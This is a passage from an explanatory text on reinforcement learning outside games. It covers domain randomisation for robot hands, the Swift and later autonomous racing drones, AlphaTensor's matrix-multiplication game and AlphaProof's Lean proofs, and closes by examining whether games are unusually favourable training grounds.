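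Domain randomisation addresses this by training on many simulators that are wrong in different ways. At the start of each episode, the program draws new physical properties and keeps them until the episode ends. These are some of the ranges, as multiples of the standard value:

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Mass of the object and the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 |
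| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3.0 |

The program also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes, and varied the colours and lighting for the network that located the block from camera images. A policy that works at only one level of friction fails in most of these episodes, so training favours policies that work across the whole range. The policy network also had memory, so it could adjust during an episode, for instance to a heavy block. Andrychowicz and colleagues left out the hand's touch sensors because they could not simulate them well.

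The policy worked on the real hand without any training on it. It found many of the grips people use, but for precise ones it tended to use the little finger, which has an extra degree of freedom on this robot.

A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the method so that the range of simulated conditions grew during training. The hand solved a Rubik's cube, but an ordinary program worked out the sequence of turns. The network learned to carry them out, which was the hard part for a robot.

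Domain randomisation is still in use. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), a study of robot hands that learn from human demonstrations, ran 16,384 randomised simulations at once on a single graphics processor.

### Swift and the measured reality gap

In drone racing, pilots steer small aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, a drone that races with only its own sensors and computer. Its reward at each step has four parts:

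- a reward for getting closer to the next gate
- a reward for pointing the camera at that gate, which helps the drone estimate its position
- a term that favours smooth commands
- a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area, which also ends the episode.

*SkyDreamer* (2025), a later drone-racing project, criticises the camera reward for introducing human bias. Even with this reward, Swift turned towards the next gate later than human pilots did.

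Swift's first policy trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds and recorded its true movements with a motion-capture system, which uses external cameras to track markers. They measured the difference between the drone's true position and its sensors' estimate, and between its actual acceleration and the simulator's prediction. They added both errors to the simulator, instead of randomising the drone's physics, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

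They also tested these two errors separately in simulation. A policy trained with perfect sensors and simplified physics could not complete a lap once they added the measured sensor errors. It also failed when they kept perfect sensors and made the physics more realistic. As in the altered games, changing either the observations or the rules was enough to prevent transfer. A policy trained with domain randomisation failed both tests too, so random variation does not help if it misses the errors that matter. The comparison favoured Swift, which had real flight data. Giving the other methods the same model of sensor errors helped them, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

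Swift flew real races against three champion pilots who had practised on the track for a week. It won 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

Swift depended on conditions like those in its training. A change in lighting could make its gate detector fail, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often kept flying after one. Its reward treated speed as a proxy for winning, which works fairly well on an empty track but leaves out the opponent. A human with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always flew for the fastest time.

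### Drone races since Swift

The strongest competition result came in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, when a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with one camera and no external tracking. The organisers chose the hall and the track, and did not allow teams to measure the track precisely.

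Unlike Swift, this drone relied on heavy domain randomisation, with most physical properties varying by 40% to 50% in training. Its small network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. It completed two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. None of its three opponents finished their heat against it, and in the final neither drone finished. The AI drone was still clearly fast, since the human winner of the race between the beaten semi-finalists took 19.14 seconds.

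The drone placed third in a race between four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. A human also won the main contest at the next championship. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that MinChan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four after the drone hit a gate in the last heat and could not recover. A researcher on the drone's team said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones could also make it lose control.

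Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to race near others by adapting AlphaStar's league to simulated races. The learning agent raced its own earlier versions three quarters of the time and otherwise faced opponents from a pool of 20 fixed policies, including some that ignored other drones. The simulator also modelled the air that each drone pushes down onto its neighbours.

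The policy then flew real drones without further training. It finished all five races against Schaepper, while he completed 53% of the course on average. In four more races, he flew against three copies of the policy, and a copy came first each time. But the drones received every competitor's position from motion capture, and Schaepper had only his camera view.

Their simulations isolate the effect of opponents. Four agents that trained together learned to take different lines around the track and almost never collided. When copies of one of those agents raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the course. The original four had learned a convention that worked with particular partners, like the drivers who learned to keep left. The league policy completed about 90% of the course against its own copies in four-drone races, but only 56% in eight-drone races.

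Agents trained alone crashed far more often than the league agents but also took first place most often. The better policy therefore depends on whether the designers value only first place or also want to avoid losing drones in crashes.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) suggests that designers can also reward success in the contest itself. Drones trained with competitive rewards learned fast flight and racing tactics without added rewards for particular ways of flying.

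### Matrix multiplication as a game

Some scientific problems have no reality gap because a computer can carry out every step exactly. One example is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and his method applied both to the blocks and within them, so two 4 × 4 matrices need 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

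Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game called TensorGame. Their agent, AlphaTensor, uses a version of AlphaZero's search and learning method, with a new network trained from scratch.

The state of the game is a three-dimensional table that records which products still need to go into which results. If we number the entries of each 2 × 2 matrix from 1 to 4, row by row, and call them a and b for the two inputs and c for the result, then c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃. The cells for (a₁, b₁, c₁) and (a₂, b₃, c₁) therefore start at 1. Eight of the table's 64 cells start at 1 and the rest at 0.

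In each move, the player specifies one multiplication by choosing a combination of entries from each input and the results that the product contributes to. The game then subtracts that contribution from the table. Multiplying a₁ by b₁ and adding the product to c₁ changes one cell from 1 to 0. One of Strassen's moves multiplies a₁ + a₄ by b₁ + b₄ and adds the product to both c₁ and c₄, which changes eight cells. Two go from 1 to 0, and the other six go from 0 to −1, so later moves have to correct those six.

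Each move gives a reward of −1, and the game ends when every cell is 0. The moves then form a correct algorithm, and the return is −8 for the usual method and −7 for Strassen's. If the player reaches the move limit first, it gets a further penalty based on what remains in the table, so it cannot gain by stalling.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. A single network trained on many matrix sizes did better than networks trained on one size at a time, so skill transferred through shared weights, but only between closely related versions of one game.

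Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, because additions and memory access also take time. Fawzi and colleagues therefore ran another version with an extra reward based on measured running time. It found faster algorithms for two kinds of chip, but those tuned for one chip did not work as well on the other.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 scalar multiplications. Its language models propose changes to programs, and an automatic test scores the results. The system still relies on an exact score, as game-trained agents do, although it does not play a game.

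### Proofs as a game

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to proofs. Their agent, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The state consists of the known facts and the goals still to prove. A move is a short command, called a tactic, that changes the state.

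Each tactic gives a reward of −1. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest branch counts toward the return. Branches of 3 and 7 tactics therefore give a return of −7, while two branches of 5 give −5, although both proofs need ten more tactics. This encourages the agent to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof needed many different problems to train on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Even a wrong translation was useful, because AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving it. Before reinforcement learning began, the network had also learned from mathematical text, computer code and 300,000 steps of human proofs.

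At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of that problem, so its success was not zero-shot transfer.

In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI passed that score and reached the gold-medal level. Human experts graded their proofs, which were written in ordinary language.

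### Are games unusually favourable?

People often argue that success in games is a poor guide to other fields because games have exact rewards, fixed rules, harmless failures and simulations that need little compute. Work on robots and proofs tests each part of this argument.

Rewards can also be exact outside games. Lean's check of a proof is as exact as the result of a chess game. But exact rewards still need careful design. Lean accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step, so Hubert and colleagues had to reject any tactic that used it. Lean also checks only the formal statement. A mistranslated problem is still useful for training, but proving it does not answer the original question, so experts translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

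A robot's simulator can also compute an exact reward, since it tracks the position of the block or drone. If training ends before the robot leaves the simulator, designers don't need to measure the reward in the real world. But the simulator cannot add a goal that the designers left out, such as Swift's need to respond to an opponent.

The main advantage of training in games is that the simulation can be exact. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an agent can train in an exact replica of the game it will play, but no such replica exists for a drone that will fly in the real world. The simulator for the Abu Dhabi drone predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision. Low computing requirements are a lesser advantage, since some games take a lot of computing to simulate. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*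 puts OpenAI Five's training at about 770 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), whereas the first policy for the drone-racing system Swift took less than an hour to train on a workstation.

Many laboratory problems have neither an accurate simulator nor an automatic checker. If each trial took a day, the 100 million steps of Swift's first training run would take about 270,000 years. This kind of training is impossible for such problems until someone builds a good enough model of the experiment.

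A game's rules are usually fixed, but they can change. OpenAI's team switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the world champions. Physical conditions change with less warning. The Abu Dhabi drone's camera shifted in its flexible mount after crashes and repairs, so Bahnam and colleagues flew the drone around the track with a cautious policy and used the images to correct the camera angles. Lean's logic stays fixed, but Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics also requires new concepts, while competition problems draw on a known library.

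Failures in training can be as harmless for a robot or a prover as they are for a game agent, because a simulated crash breaks nothing and an invalid tactic only produces an error message. Outside the simulator, a collision can destroy the robot. Training with harmless failures can even leave a policy less prepared for real collisions. Each of Swift's simulated crashes ended the episode, so the policy never practised flying on after one, which the human pilot could sometimes do in a real race.
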